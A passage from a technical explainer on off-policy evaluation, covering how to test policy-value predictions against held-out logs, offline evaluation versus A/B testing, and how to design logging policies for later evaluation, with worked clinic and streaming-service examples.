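3. Predict the policy's value, or compute the lower bound.
4. Use the held-out rewards to estimate the actual value, and compare.
5. Repeat with other environments.

The best data for the comparison in step 4 come from a period when the evaluated policy was running, because its average reward can then be calculated without policy weights. *Automated Off-Policy Estimator Selection via Supervised Learning* (2024) does this with the Open Bandit Dataset, using over 12 million records logged under the evaluated policy to calculate the reference value. The comparison also tests for a change of environment only if those records come from another site or a later period than the log.

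Most held-out logs are much smaller, so the comparison has to allow for error in both the prediction and the held-out estimate. Suppose a method predicts 0.56 with a standard error of 0.027, and the held-out hospital's records give 0.48 with a standard error of 0.04. The gap of 0.08 is about 1.7 standard errors of the difference, which is suspicious but not conclusive. Testing on several held-out environments can show whether the method's predictions are generally too high.

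A forecast should be tested at the horizon where it will be used. In the earlier example, the clinic's yearly values were 0.60, 0.58 and 0.56. A straight line through the first two years predicts the third exactly, while their average is 0.03 too high. Each year's estimate has a standard error of about 0.029, so this single test can't show which method forecasts better. It also covers only a one-year forecast, so it provides little evidence about forecasts three years ahead.

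If the analyst uses held-out environments to choose the radius, those environments can't also provide an independent test of it, so at least one other has to be set aside for the final test. Every test environment comes from the past, so even a perfect record provides no evidence about a kind of shift that didn't occur in any of them.

The voting and replication studies both compare predictions with held-out data, which is weaker evidence than the results of a later deployment. An organization that deploys a policy can get the stronger evidence by recording its prediction beforehand and comparing it with the results. With 100 treated patients at the new hospital, the observed recovery rate would have a standard error of about 0.05, which is small enough to cast doubt on a prediction of 0.56 if the true rate is 0.44.

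However, *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi, Ushiku and Saito, 2026) shows that a live A/B test, which assigns users at random to one of two policies, can pick the worse policy more often than offline evaluation does. Offline estimates of both policies use the same records, so their random errors tend to have the same sign and partly cancel in the comparison. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.03, the difference has a standard error of 0.042 when the errors are independent and 0.019 when their correlation is 0.8. Errors caused by a change in the environment don't cancel in this way unless the change affects both policies equally.

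### Planning the log for a later evaluation

An organization that expects to evaluate new policies can choose its logging probabilities with that in mind. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* derives the probabilities that minimize the mean squared error of IPW. The answer depends on what the designer knows beforehand:

| Evaluated policy | Average rewards | Best logging policy |
|---|---|---|
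| Unknown | Unknown | Choose every action equally often |
| Known | Unknown | Use the evaluated policy itself |
| Known | Known | Choose actions in proportion to $\pi(a\mid x)\sqrt{f(x,a)}$ |

These results apply to binary rewards and logging policies that satisfy overlap. When the rewards are unknown, the recommended design minimizes the largest possible error, whether or not the policy is known.

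Suppose a streaming service can recommend one of two films. Users watch the first 90% of the time when it is recommended, and the second 10% of the time. The evaluated policy recommends the first with probability 0.9, while the logging policy with the lowest variance recommends it with probability 0.96. Compared with running the evaluated policy directly, this logging policy lowers the variance per record from 0.148 to 0.112, and more users get a film they want to watch.

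The gain depends on the rewards staying the same. If the two films have swapped popularity by the time logging starts, the second film is now the more popular one but appears in only 4% of recommendations. Each view of it gets a large weight, and the variance rises to 0.304. Logging with the evaluated policy gives a variance of 0.148 whether or not the films swap. When rewards may drift, logging with a policy close to the evaluated one is safer than relying heavily on old reward estimates.

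If the reward estimates are noisy, the paper recommends caution even without drift. The designer should pull each estimate toward the average across actions, which makes the logging probabilities less extreme. If there are several candidate policies, the design should cover all of them and give extra weight to actions that some of them choose with high probability. An organization that can't implement the exact optimum can use a simpler rule that favours promising actions while still trying others. In the paper's simulations, well-tuned rules of this kind came close to the optimum.

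The theory assumes that the mix of contexts stays constant, so it covers which action to choose for a given person but not which people to include. When the patient mix changes, the choice of people can matter as much as the choice of action. If the clinic's owners expect to expand to places like the 40/60 hospital, they should recruit more patients from group B while they are still collecting the log.
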